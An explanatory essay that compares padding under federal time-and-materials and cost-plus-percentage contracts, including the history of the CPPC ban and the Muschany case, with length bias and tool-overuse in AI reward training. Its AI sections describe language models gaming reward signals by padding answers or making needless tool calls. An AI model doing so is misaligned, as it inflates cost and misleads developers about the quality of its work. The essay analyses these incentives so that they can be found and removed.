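# Padding under time-and-materials billing and length bias in AI reward signals

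## How paying for effort invites padding

Padding is effort, cost or text that a worker adds to a job because it raises the worker's pay or reward, without improving the result. It is an old problem in procurement, the buying of goods and services under contract. A builder whose profit is a tenth of the job's cost makes more from an expensive job than from a cheap one. A consultant who bills by the hour earns more if a job takes eight days instead of five.

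Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem. They train language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, by scoring what a model produces and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. If long answers score higher than short answers of the same quality, training makes the answers longer. If a web search earns points whether or not the task called for one, the model learns to search more often. The model has no financial motive and need not intend to pad its work. In both time-and-materials billing and this kind of training, the reward grows with effort even when the result stays the same.

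### Four ways of paying a contractor

Any contract has to settle who pays when a job takes more work than expected. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for purchases by United States federal agencies, has contract types that cover most of the ways to settle this.

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays a set sum for a defined result, so the seller keeps any saving and absorbs any overrun. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.202-1 Description* (2026) says the strictest form, the firm-fixed-price contract, provides "maximum incentive for the contractor to control costs".

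A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract repays the seller's actual costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. The fee does not grow with cost, though it can change if the buyer changes the work. Agencies use these contracts for research and other jobs too uncertain to price. Because the buyer covers overruns, the seller has "only a minimum incentive to control costs" (Federal Acquisition Regulation, *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts*, 2026).

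A time-and-materials contract pays fixed hourly rates plus the actual cost of materials. Each rate includes wages, overhead and profit, so the contractor profits from every billed hour and has an incentive to work slowly. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.6* (2026) allows such contracts only when nobody can estimate the extent or duration of the work with any confidence. Because these contracts offer "no positive profit incentive" for efficiency, it also requires government monitoring of the work and a ceiling price, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk.

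Cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost (CPPC) pricing repays the seller's actual costs and adds a set percentage of them as profit. Congress banned it for federal contracts during the Second World War.

To compare the four contracts, suppose a job should cost the seller $100, but the seller stretches its cost to $150 and the buyer gets the same result. The CPPC contract carries a 10% markup, the fixed fee is $10, and the fixed price is $110. Under the time-and-materials contract, the buyer pays $150 for each hour, which costs the seller $100. The job needs one hour, so stretching it means billing an hour and a half.

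| Contract | Buyer pays at $100 of cost | Buyer pays at $150 of cost | Seller's profit at $100 | Seller's profit at $150 | Seller's gain per extra dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $110 | $110 | $10 | −$40 | −$1.00 |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | $110 | $160 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| CPPC | $110 | $165 | $10 | $15 | +$0.10 |
| Time-and-materials | $150 | $225 | $50 | $75 | +$0.50 |

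The last column gives the marginal payment for effort, which is what the seller gains from one more unit of effort when the result stays the same. Time-and-materials comes out worst only because the example assumes a large hourly margin. If the seller charged $110 for an hour that costs $100, it would match CPPC. Even then, a seller on hourly rates would profit from finding cheaper labor, while a CPPC seller would earn less.

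The figures also depend on the seller's staff having no more profitable work to do. A firm with other customers waiting gives up their business when it prolongs a job. Under the fixed fee, its $10 would fall from 10% of cost to under 7%, so it has a reason to finish even though the extra work costs it nothing directly.

A fixed price rewards the seller for dropping useful work as well as useless work, so the buyer has to define the result well and check it. Sellers also charge for the risk of unexpected costs. Roser (1984), in *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts*, recounts that many contractors refused to bid lump sums for war production in the First World War, and that those who did bid often built in exorbitant allowances for the unexpected.

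Even so, the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of April 30, makes fixed-price contracts the default so that contracts reward performance "rather than cost inflation". It puts federal commitments on cost-reimbursement consulting contracts at about $120 billion in fiscal year 2024. All of that money was exposed to weak incentives, but the figure doesn't show how much of it was padding. According to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026), a revised text of the contracting rules took effect on July 15, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

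A contract labeled "fixed-price" can still pay for effort. The *FAR Overhaul*, the revised text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, includes a "firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort" contract, typically used for a research study. The government pays a fixed amount for an agreed quantity of work, and payment depends "on the effort expended rather than on the results achieved". The seller cannot raise the bill by adding hours but has no reason to finish early. Agencies may use this type of contract only with reasonable assurance that less effort would not produce the result.

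### What counts as padding

Padding is extra effort that does not improve the result and that the worker adds because it pays. Useful extra work is not padding, because it improves the result. An engineer who drills one more test hole and finds unstable ground has raised the bill but earned the money. An honest overrun is not padding either, because the worker did not add the effort for the pay. If the crew hits rock where the plans showed soil, costs rise under any contract, including a fixed-price one, where the seller has to cover them.

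Poor quality is also a different complaint from padding, because it concerns the result rather than the amount of work. A padded job can be flawless, and shoddy work often comes from too little effort, which fixed prices encourage.

Some extra work improves the result, but by less than it costs. This is not padding in the strict sense, though no sensible buyer wants it. The revised Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a contract with several incentives to include a cost incentive or constraint, so that the government does not reward improvements in performance that cost more than they are worth.

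A single invoice rarely shows why a worker did something. Comparing cases, such as similar jobs under different payment terms, gives better evidence. AI developers can go further by training the same model twice, once with a reward for effort and once without, and measuring the difference. This can show that the reward caused the extra effort without having to establish a motive.

Padding also requires some freedom to choose how much work to do. Roser observes that the official tests for CPPC assume that the contractor can control and manipulate its costs. A language model has an unusual amount of this freedom, since it can make almost any answer longer.

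### How a reward signal trains a model

In the type of training most relevant to padding, the developer gives the model a task and collects its attempts. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward signal. The training program then adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs and actions.

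*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of reward. Human raters can compare pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on those comparisons predicts which answer people would prefer. A judge, which is a language model that grades another model's work, can replace the raters. Or a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code. In all three cases the reward is a stand-in for what the developers want, which is too complicated to write down in full.

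An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps. It produces a long record, called the trajectory, of its reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer. A tool call is a request to an outside program such as a search engine or a calculator. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome with the example of a flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

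Graders can look at an agent's trajectory or its outcome. Grading the trajectory makes sense when the steps matter, as in another of Anthropic's examples, where a customer-service agent must verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. But a grader who sees the steps can also give credit for unnecessary ones.

In the comparison with contracts, the developer is the buyer, the policy is the seller, and the reward is the pay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the gap between a reward function and what people value to the gaps in contracts between people, which almost never cover every contingency. Wang and Huang (2026) formalize the comparison in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrowing from the economics of employees whose bosses can measure only part of the job. They assume only that an AI system behaves as if it pursued reward, which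 is reasonable to expect of a system trained to score well.

Selling access to a model is a separate transaction from rewarding it during training. When a company bills for access by the token (a unit of text, often part of a word, that the model generates), the company is the seller and the customer is the buyer. Long answers may then bring in more revenue, whatever the training reward was.

### When training stops adding words

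A simple formula captures the effect of paying for length:

R = quality + b × length

R is the reward, length is the number of tokens, and b is the reward added by one more token if quality stays the same. It corresponds to the marginal payment for effort under time-and-materials billing. If b is zero, training favors the length at which quality is highest. If b is positive, training favors longer answers, up to the point where the loss in quality from another token cancels the added reward.

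Suppose, for example, that quality peaks at 100 points for an answer of 200 tokens, that an answer with n tokens loses (n − 200)² / 1,000 points, and that b is 0.2. At 200 tokens the reward is 100 + 40 = 140. The next token lowers quality by 0.001 points but adds 0.2 to the length term, so the reward rises. At 300 tokens quality has fallen to 90 and the length term has risen to 60, for a reward of 150. One more token would lower quality by about 0.2 points, which cancels the gain from length, so the reward stops rising. The reward is now 10 points higher than at 200 tokens, but the answer is 10 points worse.

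Even a small bias b produces some padding, because the first padded tokens do so little harm. With b at 0.02, the highest-scoring answer is 210 tokens long and loses only a tenth of a point in quality. Reducing the bias to a tenth reduces the extra length to a tenth and the damage to a hundredth. The bad case is a task where extra words don't reduce quality at all, because nothing in the formula then limits the length and the limit has to come from somewhere else.

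In real training, the bias need not be linear in length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) splits a reward model's score into an underlying reward and a bias that varies with a trait such as length, so b is best read as the slope at a given length. Lambert also explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard objective combines the reward with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. If the reference model writes short answers, that penalty would keep the answers in the example under 300 tokens.

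The model in Wang and Huang adds a cost that the formula leaves out. They give the policy a limited budget of effort to divide among the features of its work, and compute for each feature the index

D = λ × (r / w) + (1 − λ)

where r is the weight of the feature in the reward, w is its true value to the developer, and λ is the degree to which the reward, as opposed to the developer's real aims, drives behavior. If the reward overweights length threefold and λ is one half, D for length is 2. For a feature that the reward misses entirely, D is one half. Effort therefore moves from the unmeasured feature to length, and the answer loses something besides brevity. The result shows the direction of the shift. Its size depends on λ, which researchers would have to estimate by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation.

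### Four routes by which effort comes to pay

The formula is silent on where b comes from. There are at least four routes, and they need different remedies.

The most obvious way to reward effort is an explicit bonus, such as extra points when an agent uses its tools. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports that such a bonus raised an agent's use of spreadsheet tools from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps, but none of the 48 tasks kept out of training changed lastingly from failure to success. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus for successful tool use raised the share of attempts in which a model called tools from about 20% to 100%. Of the ways to reward effort, these bonuses most resemble hourly billing and CPPC, and the developer can remove them.

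Graders can also reward effort because they take it as a sign of quality. A rater who cannot easily tell whether an answer is right may be impressed by its length or the number of sources it cites. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive when training reduces complicated preferences to a single score. They are also easier to produce than better reasoning. Reward models often score longer answers higher. Nobody specified this reward for apparent effort, so someone has to measure it before anyone can remove it.

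Training can also favor length by dividing credit unevenly, even when the grader gives length no weight. Suppose that a wrong answer scores −1 and the training rule divides that score equally among its tokens. Each token receives −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in an answer of 1,000. Training therefore pushes less hard against each token of the longer answer, so wrong answers tend to grow. The same division favors brevity in right answers, so the overall effect depends on how often the model fails. The remedy is to change how the score is divided.

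Finally, padding can arise when the reward neither favors nor penalizes effort. An outcome-only reward depends solely on whether the final result is correct. If one more search raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 90.1%, it raises the expected reward, however much computing it uses. A policy that always searches therefore collects the occasional gain and loses no reward for needless searches. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) traces part of the needless tool use in language models to such rewards. Training on a more balanced reward cut unnecessary calls by 66.7% in a smaller model and 60.7% in a larger one, without loss of accuracy.

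An outcome-only reward is closer to a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract than to a fixed-price one. It gives a set amount for a defined result, as a fixed-price contract does, but a fixed-price seller pays for its own hours. The developer pays for the computing a policy uses, and extra tokens or tool calls don't lower the policy's reward unless the reward includes a penalty for them.

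## The United States ban on cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contracts

CPPC pricing was common in the building trades by the late nineteenth century. Roser cites an 1894 case in which a New York court let a builder working at cost plus 10% add the 10% to his subcontractors' bills. In 1917 a New Jersey court refused to let a builder with similar terms bill for part of its officers' salaries, add a separate overhead charge or take 10% on the cost of financing the job. By then the United States was at war, and federal agencies were signing many cost-plus contracts.

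### Why agencies paid a percentage in wartime

Before the war, agencies usually asked for competing bids and agreed on a fixed price. In 1917, many firms refused to bid a fixed price because wages and material prices were changing too fast to predict, and many orders were for things the firms had never made, such as airplanes, heavy guns and optical glass.

Congress authorized cost-plus contracts in the National Defense Act of 1916. According to Ragothaman's *U.S. Government Begins Using Cost-Plus Contracts* (2023), the army's construction division used 250 such contracts in 1917, at a cost of about $300 million. The army's ordnance department used them for a large part of the $1.75 billion it contracted for that year. Some cost-plus contracts, such as the orders for 22,000 Liberty aircraft engines, paid a fixed profit rather than a percentage of cost, so agencies knew of an alternative to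 CPPC contracts early in the war.

According to a summary of the case for CPPC that Roser reproduces, leading construction engineers already accepted it for emergency work. It let builders start before anyone had drawn the detailed plans that a fixed-price estimate requires, and it let agencies choose contractors for their record instead of taking a risk on the lowest bidder. The summary also argued that a contractor who wasn't worried about profit could concentrate on speed, quality and the lowest practicable cost.

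The first three arguments are good reasons to reimburse costs in an emergency, but they don't justify making the profit a percentage of those costs. A fixed fee would have allowed the same early start and choice of contractor. The fourth argument is weak, since a contractor whose profit rises with spending has a reason to avoid the lowest practicable cost.

A 1941 legal manual contains a better argument for the percentage fee, which is that it adjusts to the size of the job when conditions and requirements keep changing. With a fixed fee, the two sides have to renegotiate each time the work changes. Justice Hugo Black quotes the manual in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Muschany v. United States* (1945), the leading case on the ban.

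War production did rise quickly. Roser also calls the costs "certainly excessive", but he supports this with a trade-journal editorial that defended high prices as necessary for speed. The editorial is a forecast and contains no measurement of waste.

### How much padding there was

In July 1917, three months after the United States entered the war, delegates from five federal bodies, including the War and Navy departments, warned against setting contractors' profits as a percentage of their costs. They thought contractors would be greatly tempted to inflate their own costs and those of their subcontractors, and that the government would find it difficult and burdensome to check those costs.

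In the decade after the war, officials and judges had to settle which expenses counted as costs. The Comptroller of the Treasury refused to pay one contractor for "expediters", men who traveled to find workers and hurry deliveries, but the Court of Claims later allowed the expense. The Comptroller also refused to pay for a small publication meant to raise workers' morale. Neither expense was obviously padding, and a good expediter may well have saved the government money. An auditor who examines costs one by one has to make this kind of judgment repeatedly.

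Black also quotes the most specific story of abuse, from a 1940 Senate debate. A senator described a company that built naval vessels for cost plus 10%. It charged the government for the wines, liquors and cigars on the trial trip, and for the prize given to the woman who christened the ship. It also charged for agents in China and Japan who promoted its other business, on the theory that new orders would reduce the overhead the government had to cover.

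This is one senator's account of one company, and it is partly about which expenses count as costs. A fixed-fee contract with equally lax accounting would also have paid for the cigars, but the percentage added a further 10% profit on them.

In 1936 a Senate committee on the munitions industry reported that contractors had made exorbitant profits under CPPC contracts in the First World War. High profits don't prove padding, because a generous percentage of honest costs would also produce them. Ragothaman points out that a 5% fee can bring a higher annual return on investment than a 10% fee if the job finishes quickly enough. Measuring padding would require comparing similar jobs under percentage and fixed-fee terms. The wartime agencies used both, but neither the committee's finding nor the senator's story is such a comparison.

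The case for the ban therefore rested more on the incentive than on proof of what contractors had done. Tribunals later enforced the ban on the same basis. In one dispute over a military contract, an executive was to receive a bonus of 2.5% of his company's billings. The board that heard the case ruled the arrangement illegal because it gave him the power to raise costs for his own benefit, though Roser notes there was no evidence that he had done so.

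### From a housing law to a general ban

Congress first banned CPPC on May 25, 1918, when it amended a nine-day-old housing act to forbid any work or contract under the act on a percentage basis. Roser found nothing in the legislative history to explain why. The same year, the navy decided that such contracts had nearly outlived their usefulness for buying supplies and materials. Ragothaman reports that the War Department rejected all cost-plus contracts after it consolidated its purchasing in July 1918. By then, firms had learned to forecast the cost of war goods, so they could bid for the work again.

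Ragothaman also dates a government-wide ban on percentage contracts to a bill of May 1919. Roser finds no such ban before 1940. The Senate debate of that year supports Roser, because the senator who told the story of the shipbuilder complained that nothing prevented the Secretary of War from returning to the old system.

Demands for a ban continued between the wars. In 1931 the financier Bernard Baruch told a federal commission that CPPC gave industry an incentive to waste labor and materials. Senator Gerald Nye, whose inquiry into the munitions industry began in 1934, wanted to go further and make arms manufacture a government monopoly. Congress considered about 200 bills and resolutions on war profits in these years but did not outlaw CPPC.

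To speed up rearmament, the act of July 2, 1940 gave the War Department wide discretion to negotiate contracts, on the condition that it not use cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contracts. Without competing bids, the department had less to go on in judging a price, so the form of payment mattered more. The Senate had first voted to ban the whole "cost-plus system", but negotiators from the two houses narrowed the ban to percentage contracts and expressly allowed a fixed fee.

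Congress repeated the ban in several 1941 laws, including the First War Powers Act, which it passed after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Armed Services Procurement Act, passed in February 1948, continued the ban in peacetime for the military, and a 1949 act did the same for civilian agencies.

### The four-part test

The statutory ban is one sentence long and defines nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court supplied a description of CPPC in *Muschany*, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, turned it into a test. An arrangement is CPPC if it meets four conditions:

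1. The contract sets a percentage rate of payment in advance.
2. The rate applies to the actual costs of doing the work.
3. The amount due to the contractor is uncertain when the parties sign.
4. That amount rises as the costs rise.

Under the third condition, a seller may still calculate a bid as its expected costs plus 10%, because the price is fixed once the buyer accepts the bid. The fourth condition describes a positive marginal payment for effort, which the table compares across the main cases.

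| Arrangement | Gain from one more dollar of cost | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Job Corps engineering contracts | Up to 7.5 or 10 cents on materials, subcontracts and travel | CPPC |
| Urban Data, upward price adjustment | 10 cents, up to the price first proposed | CPPC |
| Urban Data, downward price adjustment | 5 cents | CPPC |
| Burma aircraft contracts | Nothing within a cost band, $500 on entering the next | CPPC |
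| Land agent in *Muschany* | 5 cents per dollar of land price, before the government accepted | Not CPPC |

In 1983 the Department of Labor hired three architecture and engineering firms to support the Job Corps, a federal job-training program. It paid them fixed daily rates for their staff, which already included profit, and also let them add a markup of up to 7.5% or 10% to materials, subcontracts, travel and other expenses. The GAO objected to this markup. If an engineer made two trips when one was enough, the firm would collect the markup on both.

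Urban Data Systems sold to the government through a program for small businesses. One of its contracts let the price rise after an audit, with a 10% profit on the audited costs, but never above the price in the company's original proposal. A contract appeals board held the contract void from the start, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed that it was a CPPC contract. It was CPPC despite the price limit because, below that limit, each extra dollar of cost still brought ten cents of profit.

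Another Urban Data contract, for about $1.7 million of tabulating paper, is a harder case because the audit could only lower the price. Suppose a company expects costs of $100 and quotes $105, but then does the job for $90. Under a clause like Urban Data's, the price falls to $94.50 and the profit falls from $5 to $4.50. Under a true fixed price, the company would have kept the saving and made $15. The board and the court treated the contract as cost plus 5% even though the price could only fall.

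Air Force lawyers came to a similar view of a study contract that was fixed-price in name. The contract allowed up to $32,283 for expenses other than labor, and the price fell by about $1.08 for each of those dollars the contractor left unspent. The contractor therefore earned about 8 cents of profit on every dollar it spent.

The ban also covers percentage payments that the contract does not call profit. The GAO rejected several contracts that paid overhead at a set percentage of wages, in one case 115%. The parties had intended these payments to cover real indirect costs, but the payments grew with wages whether or not those costs did, so a contractor could collect more by using more labor. The Defense Department stopped using such rates in 1956, and Congress later allowed them for universities.

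The dispute over the Burma contracts was about the word "fixed". The Agency for International Development (AID) had hired contractors to maintain and supply aircraft for Burma's narcotics control program. For many items, AID repaid the contractors' actual costs and added a monthly management fee. The fee was $250 on costs up to $5,000, $750 on costs up to $10,000, $1,250 up to $15,000 and $1,750 up to $20,000. Beyond that, it rose by $500 for each additional $5,000.

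AID argued that these were several fixed fees for different levels of effort, and that the contractors had little control over their costs. The GAO replied that Congress had banned a "system of contracting", so the label made no difference, and that higher costs still meant higher profits.

The figures support the GAO's conclusion, since each fee up to $20,000 is 10% of the cost at the middle of its band ($250 is 10% of $2,500, $750 is 10% of $7,500, and so on). Within a band, another dollar of cost earned the contractor nothing. But a contractor who had spent $4,900 near the end of the month could raise its fee by $500 if it found another $101 of costs. Near the top of a band, contractors therefore had a much stronger incentive to add costs than under an ordinary 10% markup.

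### The land agent in *Muschany*

In 1940 the War Department wanted 18,000 acres at Weldon Springs, Missouri, for a munitions plant. It hired R. Newton McDowell to collect options, which were signed offers to sell at a stated price. McDowell's commission was 5% of the sale price. The landowners formally paid the commission, but both sides understood that the landowners would add it to their asking prices.

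McDowell obtained 270 options, and the department accepted all but one at the stated price. When almost half the purchases were complete, it repudiated the remaining contracts after criticism of the prices and asked the courts to set fair compensation instead. Two sets of owners insisted on the prices in their options. One of them, the Muschanys, had bought their land for $1,000 in 1939 and had given McDowell an option at $4,500. The government's witnesses valued the land at $1,972 on average, and the owners' witnesses at $4,546. McDowell's commission would be $225 on the option price, compared with about $99 on the government's figure.

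The Supreme Court majority found no CPPC contract. Justice Stanley Reed reasoned that Congress had meant to stop contractors from running up the bill after the government had promised to pay whatever the work cost. At Weldon Springs, the government could refuse any option. When it accepted one, it knew the exact price of the land and McDowell's exact fee, and neither could change afterward. Reed wrote that paying a buying agent this way might be unwise, but that no statute prohibited it.

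Black thought this missed the point of the ban. Congress had objected to percentage contracts because they push costs up, and McDowell's contract did so from the first conversation with a landowner, because he earned less the harder he bargained. According to Black, one of McDowell's representatives asked an owner to raise the price by $50 an acre, and the owner refused. McDowell also recommended a single parcel to the department at $4,500, then $10,000, then $4,900. The majority considered his dealings with other owners irrelevant, and the trial court had found no fraud in the two cases before it.

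The two opinions differ over how much the government's right to refuse protected it. Reed counted that right as a safeguard. Black pointed out that the office exercising it had three officers and about 41 civilian employees to handle between 12,000 and 15,000 parcels across the country. The office accepted the Muschany option four days after McDowell sent it, without doing its own appraisal.

Reed's reading of the statute is more natural, since a price that cannot change after signing is hard to call cost-plus. But Black understood the incentive better. The right to refuse an inflated price does little to protect a buyer who cannot tell that it is inflated, and this buyer was relying on McDowell for that information.

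By the time of the ruling, the War Department had switched from agents on commission to salaried employees and agents on fixed fees. Congress had limited commissions on the navy's land purchases to 2% of the price, which reduced but did not eliminate the agent's gain from a high price.

### Subcontracts and the present wording

In 1942 the Comptroller General, the head of the GAO, ruled that the ban also covered subcontracts, because contractors could otherwise evade it by passing work to other firms. The case involved Day and Zimmerman, a building contractor that worked for the War Department for its costs plus a fixed fee. It had given some of the work to another firm under a CPPC subcontract worth about $150,000. The subcontractor gained by raising its costs, and Day and Zimmerman had little reason to object because it could recover from the government what it paid the subcontractor.

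The rule makes an exception for subcontracts where the main contract has a firm fixed price. The main contractor then has to pay an inflated subcontract bill out of its own profit, so it has a strong reason to watch the subcontractor's costs. The government pays the agreed price even if those costs rise.

The recent overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation did not change the ban. The codified version, *16.102 Policies* (2026), states that CPPC "shall not be used". The overhauled text states that it "must not be used", and its provisions on subcontracts are the same. The Department of Energy's *Part 16*, a copy of the overhauled text from before the changes of July 2026, has identical wording on this point. Two statutes also impose the ban, so regulators could not repeal it by themselves.

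The codified version of the rule next to the CPPC ban bars agencies from using a contract type that the regulation doesn't describe, unless they obtain a formal deviation. The overhauled version permits new types unless a statute or the regulation expressly forbids them. Agencies can now devise new payment arrangements more freely, so an express ban on CPPC matters more than before.

Most agencies already follow the overhauled text as a deviation from the codified one. The formal proposal to replace the codified text on contract types appeared on September 18, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The comment period ended on October 19, and the proposal gives no date for a final rule.

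### The fixed fee and its cap

Congress still wanted contractors to take on work that nobody could price, so it kept cost reimbursement but changed how agencies paid profit. The 1940 acts allowed a fixed fee of at most 6% or 7% of the estimated cost. The law for civilian agencies later set the limit at 10%.

Under an unusual contract for free buses in Yosemite National Park, the operator recovered its expenses and received a yearly fee of 12.5% of its average investment in vehicles. A court struck the fee down because it exceeded the 10% limit. The court did not consider whether the fee was also CPPC, but Roser argues that it may have been, since each additional $100,000 of buses would have brought the operator another $12,500.

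A cap of this kind is still a percentage, but of the estimated cost rather than the actual cost. Suppose the limit is 7% and the parties estimate a job at $1 million. The fee can be at most $70,000, even if the contractor spends $1.2 million. If the contractor can persuade the agency to accept an estimate of $1.2 million before they sign, the limit rises to $84,000. The contractor no longer gains from padding the work but may gain from padding the estimate. As in *Muschany*, the government then depends on its ability to judge a figure before agreeing to it.

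The fee can still change when the agency changes the work, so it also serves the purpose that defenders of the percentage had in mind. Each change to the fee requires a negotiation, and the contractor cannot raise the fee just by spending more.

The fixed fee still gives the contractor no reward for keeping costs down, and *Subpart 16.3*, the codified rules on cost reimbursement, tries to make up for this with supervision. The contractor must have an adequate accounting system, and the agency must have the staff to check that the contractor's methods are efficient.

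An incentive fee deals with the problem more directly. The parties set a target cost and a target fee, and the fee shrinks as costs rise above the target and grows as they fall below it. If the contractor's share is 20%, it earns an extra 20 cents for each dollar it saves below the target. Some First World War ship contracts had "bonus for savings" clauses, and in 1942 the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Black, let a Bethlehem shipbuilding company keep what it had earned under them.

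The target is hard to set because, as Roser notes, the parties have to choose it before work begins, when neither has accurate information about the job. If the target is too high, the contractor collects a reward for savings it did not have to work for. The fee also has upper and lower limits, and once it reaches either one, the contract works like an ordinary fixed-fee contract.

Since July 2026 the government has also made cost-reimbursement contracts harder to choose. Guidance from the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, requires a written justification for large contracts that are not fixed-price, approved by the head of the agency or a senior delegate. The threshold is $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security and $10 million elsewhere. Research and emergency contracts are exempt, so the government can still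 reimburse costs without this approval in conditions like those of 1917.

A fixed fee can also pay for effort directly, depending on what the contractor must do to earn it. In the "completion" form, the contractor normally has to deliver a specified product, such as a final research report, to receive the whole fee. If the work runs over the estimate, the government can require more work and cover the added cost without raising the fee. In the "term" form, the contractor promises a set amount of effort over a set period. It receives the fee if the agency finds its performance satisfactory and the contractor states that it has put in the promised effort. The contractor has no more reason to finish early than under a firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contract. Under the regulation, the completion form is preferred whenever the agency can define the work well enough to estimate its cost.

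## Time-and-materials contracts and the evidence on billed hours

The ban on CPPC did not cover time-and-materials contracts, which also pay for effort. The hourly rate includes profit, so the contractor earns more when the job takes longer.

### How the contract works

The agency and the contractor agree on a fixed hourly rate for each category of labor, such as technician or senior engineer. According to the Department of Energy's copy of the overhauled regulation, each rate applies only to workers who meet the qualifications for that category. A contractor may not bill a trainee at the senior engineer's rate, but it still profits more by sending the lowest-paid worker who qualifies.

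Materials include parts, supplies, travel, computer charges and incidental services from subcontractors, and the agency normally reimburses them at cost. The contractor may also recover the cost of handling materials, but only if the hourly rate clearly excludes it. A labor-hour contract is the same arrangement without the materials.

Before the work starts, the contracting officer, who signs for the government, must record in writing that no other type of contract is suitable. If the contract could run longer than three years, a more senior official must approve this finding. The officer must also explain how the agency will move later purchases of the same work toward a fixed price. The White House order of April 2026 added a requirement for a written justification to the head of the agency. The dollar thresholds for senior approval apply to both hourly and cost-reimbursement contracts.

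Under the regulation's description, a time-and-materials contract gives the contractor no profit incentive for "cost control or labor efficiency". This understates the problem, because an hourly rate that includes profit also rewards inefficiency, as the contractor earns more profit by billing more hours. A fixed fee lacks the incentive for efficiency too, but the profit doesn't grow with the hours.

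Once work is under way, one of an agency's two main protections is the ceiling price, which is the most it will pay. Suppose a job needs 140 hours, the agency pays $150 an hour, each hour costs the contractor $100, and the ceiling is $30,000.

| Hours worked | Agency pays | Contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | $21,000 | $7,000 |
| 170 | $25,500 | $8,500 |
| 200 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| 230 | $30,000 | $7,000 |

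Each unnecessary hour adds $50 to the contractor's profit until the total reaches 200 hours, after which each hour costs the contractor $100. The ceiling therefore limits the padding to 60 hours, or $9,000, but doesn't discourage the contractor from padding up to that limit.

A ceiling of $22,500 would leave room for only ten unnecessary hours. But the agency chose an hourly contract because it could not estimate the work, so it cannot know that 150 hours would be enough. The less it knows, the higher it has to set the ceiling, which leaves more room for padding. It can also raise the ceiling later, once the contracting officer analyzes the pricing and documents the decision. By then the job may be half finished, and changing contractors could cost more than paying for the extra hours.

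The other protection is surveillance by officials, who have to watch the work closely enough to be reasonably sure that the contractor is using efficient methods. Roser describes the supervision as almost constant, which makes the contracts hard to administer. Officials also need to know roughly how long each task should take, but for a job that nobody could estimate in advance, they may have to learn this from the contractor.

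### Why the CPPC ban allows hourly rates

Hourly rates pass the GAO's four-part test because they are dollar amounts set in advance rather than percentages of what the contractor spends. If the contractor's wages rise by $10 an hour, its profit on each hour falls by $10, because the rate stays the same. Under a CPPC contract with a 10% markup, the government would reimburse the $10 and add $1 of profit.

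A percentage markup on materials fails the test. In 1967 the GAO reviewed a Department of Agriculture time-and-materials contract that paid for materials at cost plus 15% for overhead and 10% for profit. It told the department to cancel the contract and buy the work another way. If both percentages applied to the purchase price, a contractor would earn $50 more profit on a $1,000 pump than on a $500 pump. It would also collect $75 more for overhead, even if the expensive pump took no more handling.

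The Air Force study contract in the previous section also paid for up to 15,053 hours of engineering labor, and its price fell if the contractor used fewer. According to Roser, the Air Force's lawyers were concerned about the formula for non-labor expenses rather than the one for hours, although a contractor that finished early would lose revenue under the hourly formula too.

The law therefore depends on the payment formula, which is a poor guide to how much a contractor gains from padding. In the Job Corps case, the unnecessary second trip would have brought the firm a markup on the travel and more days billed at a daily rate that included profit. The markup on a $500 fare would be at most $50, and the profit on two more days of an engineer's time could easily be larger.

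Roser recognizes that hourly contracts give the contractor little incentive to control direct costs, which is also the main fault of CPPC. He still considers hourly contracts acceptable with appropriate surveillance. But the GAO had once accepted percentage fees on similar grounds, as long as the contract had an absolute cost limit and the government supervised the spending, and it had given up that view by 1954. Time-and-materials contracts still depend on a cost limit and government supervision.

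### The case for paying by effort

The best argument for paying by effort is that plans change. The economists Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis make this argument in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), a theoretical paper based on practices in private construction.

In their model, the buyer first decides how detailed a design to pay for. A more detailed design costs more but leaves fewer surprises. The buyer then offers either a fixed-price or a cost-plus contract, and the seller decides how hard to work to keep costs down. If the design proves inadequate, the two sides have to agree on a change.

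A fixed price gives the seller a strong incentive to save money. But the seller can demand a new price for anything outside the original design, and the bargaining may delay or prevent a worthwhile change. Under a cost-plus contract the seller has little reason to save, but the buyer can order a change and pay what it costs. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that simple projects should have detailed designs and fixed prices, and complex projects less complete designs and cost-plus contracts.

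Suppose a fixed price would lead the seller to save $10,000, but each change to the plans would cost $4,000 in bargaining and delay. With one change, the fixed price is better by $6,000. With five, cost-plus is better by $10,000. Cost-plus becomes the better choice once there are three changes.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions that the buyer can verify what the seller spent but not how hard it tried to save, and that neither side has private knowledge before signing of what will go wrong. Without the second assumption, a seller that could see a design was faulty might bid low and plan to profit from the changes, which is a different problem.

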